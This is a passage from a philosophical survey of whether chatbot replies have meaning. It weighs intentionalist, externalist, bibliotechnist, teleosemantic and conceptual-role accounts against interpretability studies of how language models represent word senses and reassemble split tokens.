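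Suppose a speaker intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but picks the wrong word and says "Rats belong to the family felidae." Stone and Stojnić observe that this is false, not meaningless. In a trivia contest, the speaker would lose points even if everyone realised it was a slip. But the speaker didn't intend to use the word "rats", so if it still has its ordinary meaning, an intention to use it with that meaning isn't necessary.

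An intentionalist can answer that the speaker intended to speak English, and that this general intention covers whatever English word comes out. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that a general intention may determine which language someone is speaking. The slip would then show only that a speaker doesn't need a separate intention for each word, and a model with no intentions would still fail the intentionalist's test for meaning.

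This is a reasonable answer, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to change their account to give it. On their definition, an implicit intention consists in a thought's role in producing the utterance. The thought that led to "Rats belong to the family felidae" was about cats, so the speaker intended to say something about cats. By convention "rats" cannot mean cats, and the speaker had no intention about rats, so on their account the word would have no literal meaning. To avoid this result, they would have to say that a general intention to speak English is sometimes enough, and that conventions then determine what the word means. They would also need a new reason to think that only an intention can bring a word under those conventions.

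### Which word somebody has uttered

Stone and Stojnić, drawing on Stojnić's earlier work, argue that an utterance of "racket" is the word for a noise because of the entry that the speaker's mind selected and the history of that entry, not because of the speaker's intentions. The word for a tennis racket goes back through the names of games in French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of one. On their account, two utterances are of the same word if the entries behind them go back, from speaker to speaker, to the same coining. A wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand has not produced a word, because no entry was involved.

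This account also explains why Sita said something false about the window. She thought she saw an animal, so she selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat the case as evidence for intentions, but when nothing goes wrong, a speaker selects the word she intends, so we can't use cases like Sita's to determine whether selection or intention matters. Slips let us test this, because the speaker selects a word other than the one she intends, and our judgements follow the word she selected.

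Stone and Stojnić also answer Kripke's aardvark case, saying that the owner has coined a new name that happens to be spelled like the old one. Their evidence is the sentence "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath", which nobody can understand as about the emperor in the first half and the pet in the second. If they are right, the owner hasn't failed to pass on the emperor's name, because the pet's name is a different word. An intentionalist will reply that it is a different word because the owner decided to name the pet, and such a decision is an intention. Stone and Stojnić hold that the circumstances of the naming and the rules of discourse fix what the new name refers to. That may explain why the name refers to this aardvark, but it is less clear that it explains how the owner coined a name without intending to.

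Stone and Stojnić apply their account to chatbots by comparing them with a chess program. Its outputs are moves in chess because its designers built it to act according to the rules, even if it doesn't intend to follow them. They think a chatbot's outputs can be English in the same way. But they also need something in the model to serve as lexical selection. A model's vocabulary may contain only one token for "bat", so choosing that token can't determine whether the model is using the word for the animal or the word for the equipment. They look for the difference in the model's internal activity as it processes and generates text. Both their defence of meaningful outputs and the case against implicit intentions therefore depend on how models represent word senses.

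### Tokens, training and chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions, and their first reason is tokenisation. Many models use byte-pair encoding, which begins with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. The resulting tokens are frequent strings that need not be words or meaningful parts of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that information about which strings have meanings is lost before the model processes the text.

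Some tokens fit this description well. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which corresponds to "north" or "east". But byte-pair encoding keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, as *From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains.

Models can also recombine the pieces of a split word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 normally receives as one token and split them, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They compared the vector (the list of numbers with which the model represents a token) at the last piece with the vector for the whole word, both taken near the end of the network. When the two vectors were most alike, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78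 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they were least alike.

To find out how this works, Busigin and Pinter transferred internal activity between words. Llama 2 rebuilt "error" badly from its pieces, "err" and "or". When they replaced the signal that "or" received from "err" with the signal from "po", the model's final vector moved towards the vector for "poor". Across more than six thousand pairs of this kind, replacing the signal in one early layer closed 53 per cent of the gap on average. They found the same two-stage process in twelve models, in which one component carries information from the earlier pieces and another combines it with the last piece.

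The process sometimes fails. After "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. The main experiments also leave out words that the tokeniser always splits, since these have no whole-word vector for comparison. Even so, the results count against the claim that tokenisation destroys the information, because a model can often reconstruct which word it has received.

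The second reason concerns training. A model learns to predict tokens, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical relations between tokens. They add that engineers can train the same kind of network on protein sequences or brain scans, and that the network has no way of knowing which kind of data it was given.

But a system's training objective doesn't determine what the system learns to represent in order to meet it. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket", which appears near "tennis" and "serve" in some passages and near "din" and "banging" in others. A model predicts the surrounding words better if it represents the two uses differently, so training should push their vectors apart. An untrained network is equally suited to English and to proteins, but training on one produces different weights from training on the other, and any beliefs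 the network had would depend on those weights.

The third reason is that a model chooses each token partly at random. Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She could phrase her answer in several ways, but all of them would describe the route she has in mind. A model's candidate tokens can lead to different claims, and each choice affects the ones after it. The same question can therefore get a true answer one time and a false one that contradicts it another time. How much the answers vary depends on a setting called the temperature.

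This is a good reason to doubt that a stable belief lies behind every answer, but a weaker reason to deny that an answer has a meaning. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and it would be strange if an engineer could give a model's outputs meaning by changing that setting. When one answer has nearly all the probability, as "Madrid" may after the question about Spain, the random choice affects little beyond the wording. Chance would rule out an intention only if nothing in the model determined what the reply would convey before the program chose the tokens.

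### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most specific claim, for which they cite Lake and Murphy, is that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment. If so, nothing inside the model could correspond to Sita's two concepts.

The claim is true of the input embedding, the vector that a model looks up for each token at the start. But every layer then changes that vector using the vectors of other tokens in the text. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can acquire different ones in later layers.

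Lake and Murphy's *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) makes the same distinction. It reports a test that scored how similar the final-layer vector for "bank" was to those for related words in BERT, an early language model from Google.

| Word compared with "bank" | "She sees the bank." | "She swims toward the bank." | "She deposits it at the bank." |
|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
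| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In BERT, "bank" was closest to "shore" and "beach" when the sentence was about swimming, and to "ATM" and "treasury" when it was about a deposit. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, behaved similarly with "bank" but treated "lead" as an advantage even in "She lifted the lead." So the work that Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite for the claim that a word has a single vector contains evidence that the vector changes with the word's sense, at least for some words in some models.

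Later studies have looked at where in the network this happens. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's vectors into separate features. From around the sixth layer, different senses of a word were more likely to activate different features.

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) gave GPT-2 and two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, more than 150 pairs of sentences. Each pair used the same word in two unrelated senses, such as "bear" in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief." In all three models, the vectors for the ambiguous word were furthest apart in the middle layers. In Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the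 early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones, on a scale from 0 to 2.

They also tested whether these differences affect what the model predicts. They replaced the word's vector in one sentence with its vector from the other, ran the remaining layers, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the vector. In Qwen, about 24 per cent matched after a swap in the early layers, 66 to 69 per cent in the middle layers, and 95 per cent in the late layers. The late result is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the last vector. The middle result is more informative, because much of the processing happens after the swap.

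The experiment has a weakness as evidence about word senses. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for a word can reflect only the text up to that word. Scott and colleagues' example pair for the swaps is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to "bank", so the vectors for "bank" must be identical too. Likewise, "river" can't affect the vector for "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", because it comes later. Where the earlier text does differ, the difference between the vectors may reflect the topic rather than the sense of one word. Scott and colleagues did check Llama's vectors for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. That makes word order an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out topic,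 because the reordered sentences share one.

In a chat, the prompt comes before the reply, so the vector for a word in the reply can reflect the prompt. For example, "bat" can have one vector in a reply to a question about flying mammals and another in a reply about cricket, and this difference can affect whether the model goes on to mention wings or a handle. But the model computes these vectors only once the word is part of the text. The choice of "bat" depends on the model's state just before the word, and the experiments on word senses provide less evidence about that state.

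Models can also identify the senses of words in text. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on choosing the right sense of a word from those listed in WordNet, a large database of English. The leading models were right about 95 per cent of the time, and the best scored 95.6 per cent. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers often disagreed. The task was multiple choice, which is easier than producing a definition, and it concerned words that other people had written. But a system that didn't distinguish between senses of a word, such as the two meanings of "bat", couldn't do it this well.

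The argument relies on the claim that models have only one vector for "bat", which is false in the relevant sense. Models' internal states vary with the sense of a word and affect their outputs, which is part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for an implicit intention. They can still reply that these states have no content. As they point out, we could interpret any set of vectors in many ways, and a state that separates animal vocabulary from sports vocabulary might not be about animals. But this is a different objection, because they would be granting that the model distinguishes the two uses of "bat" and asking what would make either state about bats.

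### If only one premise is false

Suppose that models have no intentions, but that words can have meaning without them. Then the argument gives no reason to think that Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is meaningless. To show that the sentence has a meaning, we need a positive account such as Stone and Stojnić's. If their account is right, the reply is a true English sentence, though it would still be wrong to say that Claude meant anything by it. A false reply would be a false sentence, but not a lie, since a liar means what he says and intends his audience to believe it.

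A weaker version of the requirement might also be defensible. Perhaps words keep their standing meanings without intentions, but intentions are needed to settle ambiguities and determine what "she" or "tall" contributes on a particular occasion. Then the reply about Madrid would come close to expressing a complete claim, while "He's quite tall" would often express none. How much a chatbot said would depend on how much its words left open, and on whether rules of language or the user's prompt could settle the rest.

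Suppose that words do need intentions to have meaning, but that some models have intentions. Whether a reply was meaningful would then depend on what happened inside the model that produced it. If GPT-2 had no state that distinguished lead the metal from being in the lead, its word "lead" might have no definite meaning, even if the same word from another model did. Stone and Stojnić find this kind of result unattractive. They imagine the same conversation produced by hidden human workers, by a simple program that stitches together existing text, and by a neural network. An intentionalist may have to judge each case differently, although the user reads the same words. Intentionalists can accept this, since they already think that marks made by a person can have meaning when the same marks made by an ant do not.

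If the model's intention fixes the meaning of a reply, the prompt can contribute only indirectly, by helping to cause that intention. If no intention is necessary, and the rules of the language apply to the whole conversation, then the prompt can be part of what makes "him" refer to Stanley, whatever is going on inside the model.

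## Meaning taken from training text, the language community or the designers

If a reply can have meaning without anybody intending it, something other than an intention must connect "Madrid" in Claude's reply with the city. The obvious candidate is the history of the word. English speakers have long used "Madrid" for that city and written about it, and models learn from large amounts of that writing. Several philosophers hold that a reply takes its meaning from this history or from the people who built the model, so it means something before any user reads it. They disagree about how the reply gets its meaning from these sources.

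### Lucy and Peano

Externalism about reference is the view that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell. Lucy has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and later repeats this to her maths teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano. Her only belief about him is wrong, and she could not tell him from any other mathematician. She refers to him because she got the name from people who used it for him.

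Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can be in Lucy's position because its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". They are replying to critics who objected that a model has access only to the forms of words, and that forms don't determine what words refer to. If a model acquires "Peano" by interacting with a community that uses the name for Peano, the model's use of the name refers to Peano. The prompt may cause the model to produce the name, but it plays no part in determining whom the name refers to.

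The example shows that someone can refer to a thing while knowing almost nothing about it, so a model's lack of information about Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him. It is less clear that training on text counts as interacting with a community, as Lucy does when she talks to her teacher, who can correct her.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye mainly object that borrowing a name requires the intention Kripke described, and they adapt his aardvark case to Lucy. If she names a pet aardvark "Peano", she isn't referring to the mathematician when she calls it, although she got the word from the same website. The word's history before it reached her is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why the reference differs.

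Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this. They say that if borrowing a name takes an intention, it must be a very undemanding one that most speakers couldn't articulate, no more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy's deference lies in the concept of Peano that she formed from the website, and that she would need a second concept for the aardvark. This brings back the dispute about implicit intentions.

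But the aardvark example may not show that a borrower needs an intention at all. Lucy does something unusual by giving the name a new bearer, which shows that a decision can break the link with Peano. When nobody makes such a decision, the link may hold without any further intention.

### Koch's chain and Green's reply

Koch tries to explain what maintains the link. He starts from Kripke's picture, in which speakers pass a name along a chain that began with a "baptism", when someone gave the name to its bearer. According to Green's reply, Koch considers two readings of what it takes to join the chain. On the stricter reading, a speaker who says "Obama" must explicitly intend to use the name as the person she heard it from did. On the looser reading, it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently, so a model with no intentions would qualify automatically.

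Green thinks the looser reading is too loose. If a speaker who had been talking about "Barack Obama" told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to him, but the looser reading would still count her as having done so. He prefers a reading that requires an intention but allows it to be implicit.

Unlike the looser reading, Koch's account requires some mechanism to ensure that later uses of a name continue the earlier ones. In people this mechanism is usually an intention. Koch argues that in a model it is the design, since engineers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the training texts do.

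Green disputes this. A model builds vectors from the statistical distribution of words, and people don't appear to learn words that way. People also use words in ways that a model without perception cannot, such as to describe a beach ball in front of them as red. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler similarly objects that training treats internet posts only as data about sequences of words. Someone who counted how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer would likewise make no use of what Kant and Ayer meant.

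Koch claims more than he needs, which is only that "Obama" refers to the same man in the output as in the training text. Two people can use a name for the same man after learning it in very different ways. Lucy's use of "Peano" still referred to Peano, though it had little in common with his colleagues' use. Wheeler's comparison with counting words also leaves out that a count produces a number, whereas a trained model produces "Obama" again, in the sorts of sentences in which people use it for Obama, because people used it that way. Whether this kind of continuity is enough for reference depends on whether a chain of names has to run through minds.

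Green's argument does not rely on the chain. He uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as part of a certain vocabulary and in line with a certain grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means could still say it knowing that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb. They would then have produced real Swahili, in which "mbwa" refers to dogs, and might have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled in the shape of the same sentence would not form words. Models have a sophisticated command of grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "not", "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming something.

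But sensitivity to grammar can't explain which meaning a word has. A language could have the same words and grammar as Swahili, except that "mbwa" refers to cats. Someone could be equally sensitive to the nouns and verbs of both languages. The word refers to dogs because it comes from Swahili, whose speakers use it for dogs. So Green still needs a history something like Koch's, though he can leave open how each speaker became part of it.

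### Many people with one name

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever drop the speaker's attitudes from the account. They suggest thinking of the information someone associates with a name as a file. If Lucy learns that Peano was Italian, she adds that to her file on Peano, which also contains her mistake about incompleteness. The file is about whoever is the dominant causal source of the information in it, even if some of it is false of that person. In the version for machines, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training.

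They object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has just one vector for the name. Perhaps none of these people is the dominant source of that vector. If a famous boxer is, then a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer.

This objection partly depends on the claim that a name always has the same vector. But as with "bat", later layers can represent "Muhammad" differently in a text about boxing and a text about banking, so a model could have something like separate files for people who share a name. Green adds that shared names cause the same problem for people. If the training text contains many mentions of Aristotle the philosopher and of Aristotle Onassis, the shipping magnate, then "Aristotle" is ambiguous. In a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, it will refer to the philosopher, and in one about Jackie Onassis,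 it will refer to the magnate. Sometimes there may be no fact about which man is meant, but Green thinks that is also true of some things people say.

The credit score is a harder case because the customer may not appear in the training text, and then no file from training could be about him. But his name and score must have reached the model somehow, and in a chat they come from the prompt, supplied either by him or from the bank's records. A simpler example is a user who writes "My cat Biscuit won't eat" and gets the reply "Take Biscuit to a vet." The training text may mention a few other cats called Biscuit, but if the name in the reply refers to this cat, it does so because the user had just used it for her.

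If the reference of a name passes along a chain from one user to the next, the prompt can be a link in that chain. It can be the whole reason why "Biscuit" refers to a particular cat, though it has nothing to do with why "Madrid" refers to Madrid. Cappelen and Dever's principle mentions only training, but it describes one way a system can denote something and doesn't rule out others.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper worry is that most effects don't represent their causes. If a vector carries no information about the boxer, it doesn't become a representation of him just because texts about him helped to shape it. This is a serious problem for Cappelen and Dever, who need something inside the model to serve as a file. It matters less to someone who thinks the history belongs to the word and nothing in the model has to represent anyone.

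### From photocopies to new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers to defend a view they call bibliotechnism. It develops the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a "cultural technology" like a library or a printing press. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their outputs must be derived meaning. This is harder to accept for models than for photocopiers, because models produce sentences that nobody has written before, and these have no original.

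Lederman and Mahowald begin their explanation of how a new sentence could inherit a meaning with programs much simpler than language models. One picks single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is a copy of somebody's "Shakespeare" and refers to the poet. It might also print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but they hold that this string would not be a meaningful sentence, because only chance put the words together. A slightly better program picks each word based on the one before it. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "Shakespeare" affects the choice of "plays" only through "wrote", and they doubt that such a program's longer sentences mean anything as wholes.

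Another program takes a sentence that someone gives it and replaces each name with a random name from its training text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that this is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought of it before. The name comes from the training text, the rest comes from the input, and the program reliably preserves the grammar of the input. (The input works like a prompt here, and the output takes most of its meaning from it.)

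Grammar alone isn't enough, since some grammatical strings make no sense. Their example is "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". They suggest that the property a model needs to pass on is intelligibility. A string is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of that language. For a new sentence to have derived meaning, the model that produced it must be causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text, and they offer a rough test for this:

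1. If the training text were intelligible, would the outputs reliably be intelligible?
2. If the training text were not intelligible, would the outputs reliably not be intelligible?

Modern models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. After training on ordinary English they nearly always produce text that people can understand, and after training on gibberish they would produce gibberish. Their output doesn't have to be accurate, because a false sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible. On this account, each word inherits its meaning from earlier uses, and the model's sensitivity to intelligibility supplies what Lederman and Mahowald call the "glue" that makes the words a sentence.

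### The same text in a different language

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail this test. They imagine a language called English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the writers of the training text had spoken English\*, and the text had exactly the same statistical properties, the model would have the same weights and give the same replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model is sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility in our world, not to intelligibility itself.

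Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the weights would be the same whether the training text was in English or English\*, but the same reasoning applies to a photocopier. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. If a speaker of English\* had written a book with exactly the same letters but a quite different meaning, the photocopier would produce the same pages from either book, so it isn't sensitive to what the letters mean. A copy of Carson's book still has the meaning of her book, because hers is the one somebody copied. Someone who believes that replies inherit their meaning from the training text can likewise say that the two models' identical replies would be in English if English speakers wrote that text and in English\* if speakers of English\* did. If the objection showed that the replies were meaningless, it would also show that photocopies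 are.

English\* also isn't a case of unintelligible training text, because its speakers can understand their own books and could understand what a model trained on those books produced. Changing English to English\* changes only the language in which the text is intelligible. The model's use of statistics doesn't matter either. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier responds to features of the ink, and that this has no bearing on whether the copied words have meaning.

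Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that we can interpret any string by the conventions of some possible language. If intelligibility requires no more than this, it gives a reply only ersatz meaning. If intelligibility requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's, then nothing a model produces is intelligible, because a model has no interpretation to match. Lederman and Mahowald can answer that they mean the conventions of English, an actual language, and that the model's words belong to English because they are copies of English words.

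The comparison with photocopies is weakest where Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why photocopies have meaning. A copier preserves the meaning of the original, whereas a person copying *Silent Spring* carelessly by hand could make mistakes bad enough to lose it. Most of a model's replies don't preserve the meaning of any earlier sentence, and they have no author in the way that *Silent Spring* has Carson. Photocopying provides no evidence that "glue" is enough, since a copier never puts words together. The program that swaps names is better evidence. Anyone who agrees that its "Plato was born in 1564" is a false sentence has accepted that words and structure from different places can make a meaningful whole. Someone who thinks every sentence needs an author who means something by it will not agree that the Plato sentence is false.

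### Marion Starlight

Even if a model's words can inherit their meaning from training text, new names are a problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts that would let the user guess who it was. The reply described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, which oversaw the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But nobody in the training text had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference to him from that text.

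They also describe a task in which a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts, because they didn't exist until the model produced them.

If the bearer of a new name doesn't come from the training text, it might come from other people's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's replies during training, but they expect that models trained without this stage could also do the task well enough. They find an appeal to readers more promising, but readers can get information from things that have no linguistic meaning. A frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". An English speaker could use the croak to predict the weather, but the frog would not have produced the English word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the Robespierre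 case is some evidence that models have intentions, because an intention to refer to him would easily explain it. They also have some sympathy for a simpler response, that most of a model's text has derived meaning but its new names don't refer to anyone.

Stone and Stojnić reply that the circumstances and the rules of discourse fix the name's bearer, as with the aardvark's name, and that an intention doesn't, even when a person makes the name up. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and gives much the same description of Marion Starlight. The friend has in mind Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution, but has misremembered the facts. Stone and Stojnić hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre.

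This verdict is open to doubt. What Lucy said about Peano was true of Gödel, but she was still talking about Peano. If the friend announced that the answer was Barras, the other players might complain that the clues were wrong, which suggests they would take "Marion Starlight" to be a name for Barras. Stone and Stojnić could answer that the friend, unlike Lucy, was introducing a new name rather than using an existing one. A description can determine who a new name refers to, as when the police name an unknown murderer after his crimes.

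But a description can determine who a name refers to only if it fits just one person. Much of what GPT-4 wrote also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served with Robespierre on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. If the reference depended on the description alone, the name might not definitely refer to either man. An intention could determine the reference, but only if something in the model picked out one of them.

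The prompt also helps to determine whom "Marion Starlight" refers to. If a user had asked for the opening of a novel about an invented revolutionary and received the same text, the name would have referred to nobody. The actual prompt asked for true facts about a real person, so the text is a riddle with an answer. The name's reference can therefore change with the prompt even when the reply stays the same, which suggests that the prompt does more than cause the reply. But the prompt alone can't determine the reference, because it doesn't specify which historical person the reply is about.

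Lederman and Mahowald reject a similar proposal, that the intentions of the user who wrote the prompt determine whom the name refers to. They imagine that a program generating random words happens to produce their prompt and that the model gives the same reply. No user intended anything, but it still seems to them that the name would refer to Robespierre. If so, the user's intentions are unnecessary, although the words of the prompt might still matter. The example is awkward for them, however, because they hold that a sentence produced by such a program has no meaning as a whole. A meaningless prompt isn't a request for facts about a real person, so it is hard to see why the reply should be a riddle about Robespierre rather than a piece of fiction about no real person.

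### Words that have a function

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) argues that we should judge whether model outputs have meaning by theories of how words get their meaning, not by theories of how thoughts do. A person who uses a word relies on a language that already exists, so using words meaningfully may require less than having thoughts. Grindrod takes up Emma Borg's point that intentions may have been needed to set up a linguistic convention but not every time someone follows it.

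One theory Grindrod uses comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. On this theory, each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can deal with the bearer directly and add to this information, while consumers only use information that others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that a model is a consumer of every name it uses. On this view, models have a real place in the language, but they depend on people who have dealt with the bearers, without whom there would be no naming practices.

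His evidence is that models have stored the relevant information, since they can answer questions about the bearer of a name and rephrase or expand their answers. Early models such as BERT and GPT-2 also gave promising results when tested on whether a name in a sentence stood for a person, a place or an organisation. These results are weaker evidence than the flexible answers, because someone can tell that "Barbara" is a person without knowing which Barbara it is.

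Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to explain names with several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and needs a replacement. One possibility he mentions is Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as the way a conversation continues, can help determine what a word referred to. If that is right, both the prompt and the user's next message could affect what a name in the reply referred to.

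Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory that people keep using a word or grammatical form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, which she calls its stabilising function. The function of declarative sentences is to produce true beliefs in hearers. They do this by corresponding to states of affairs, much as a bee's dance corresponds to the location of nectar. A particular sentence has this function because of the history of sentences like it, even if it fails to produce a belief, and regardless of what is in the speaker's mind.

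Grindrod says a word is meaningful on an occasion only if its function helps explain why it occurs there. An ant's trail that happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned" fails this condition, because the function of the words played no part in producing it. He thinks a program that picks each word by looking only at the previous one is also too crude to meet the condition. But a large model has become sensitive to many of the factors that led people to use each word, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it. When someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Madrid" is a likely reply because people have used that name to tell one another about that city. The question also helps explain why the name appears, but the name had its function before the question was asked.

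Neither Grindrod nor Lederman and Mahowald say how sensitive a program has to be before its sentences have meaning. They agree about the extremes, but there may be no sharp line between those extremes. Grindrod admits that a word's function explains a model's output differently from a person's, because the model's output comes from a massive analysis of past usage. He also leaves open how a word like "that" gets its reference when a model produces it. People who deny that the speaker's intentions settle the reference often appeal to gestures, intonation or what is in view, and a model has little access to any of these.

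### What the designers intended

Wheeler also draws on Millikan, but he derives the function from the designers' intentions. Although he denies that a model joins Kripke's chains, he thinks its outputs are true or false because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences. He compares it to his thermostat, whose display states that the temperature is 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit. The thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be true because someone designed the device to state the temperature.

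Wheeler thinks design is not enough without the training text. He imagines an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without being designed or trained on anything people wrote. He holds that the duplicate would not be providing truths, even if it produced the same sentences as the original. The example is modelled on Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of Davidson whose words, according to Davidson, mean nothing.

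His other example is an email from a bank. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where they receive messages that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man when a message goes out, but each message still refers to one of them. This is because he filled in a form, and the bank's staff set up a system to write to people who fill in its forms.

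Stone and Stojnić agree that messages like this get their meaning from their design, but they think chatbots are different. The designers of a form letter write the text and decide which customer details go where. The designers of a program that turns weather data into a forecast decide how its sentences should express the data. In both cases, we can trace what the text conveys to the designers' decisions. A chatbot generally has no such data to express, and its designers don't decide which words should express what. When ChatGPT referred to Amanda Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided that the reply should refer to them or use that phrase.

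Wheeler could reply that a general intention is enough. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a very precise thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever thought about. Its maker intended any number on the display to stand for the corresponding temperature, and this rule gives every possible reading a meaning in advance. An intention that a chatbot should produce true and relevant sentences provides no such rule, because we can't tell whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" fulfils it unless we already know what the sentence means.

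The designers might also intend people to read the outputs as English, which would help explain why the outputs are English sentences and not just patterns that resemble them. But "Madrid" would still get its meaning from English speakers, not from the designers. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the designers' intentions are needed even for the outputs to count as English. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. They say it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful text.

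Some chatbots are closer to form letters than Stone and Stojnić's contrast suggests. A bank could put a customer's record in the prompt and instruct the model to tell him his credit score. If the reply is "Muhammad, your score is 710", someone at the bank has decided what information it should convey, though not how to word it. This doesn't settle whether the model is speaking on the bank's behalf. But the bank's decision reaches the reply through the prompt and covers only what the bank asked for, so it doesn't cover anything the model adds, such as a remark that 710 is a stunning score.

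## Whether the model's internal states have content of their own

The history of English, the designers' aims and a bank's decisions all lie outside the model. When a traveller says "Madrid is the capital of Spain", her words also express a thought that is about Madrid whether or not anybody interprets her. If a model has internal states that are about Madrid in this way, its reply may express them as her words express her thought. This is the strongest sense in which a reply could have "intrinsic" meaning. Some philosophers look for the content of such states in their relations to one another, and others in their relations to the world.

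### Content from relations between states

Conceptual role semantics holds that a state's content is its role among other states, including which states lead to it and which it leads to. *Meaning without reference in large language models* illustrates this with postage stamps. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that ants make out of pheromones. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept doesn't get its content from the things it refers to. Its content comes, roughly, from the idea that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a new way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

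Role can also explain how people think about things they can barely describe. Most people who know the equation f = ma couldn't say what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning because they know how force, mass and acceleration relate.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn the roles of concepts, meaning how they relate to one another, from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so the writing is evidence of those relations, much as the moon's movement is evidence about gravity. A model that assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters to get them delivered has acquired part of the role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill hold that a model's words carry the meaning that goes with these roles, because the model's internal states cause its words.

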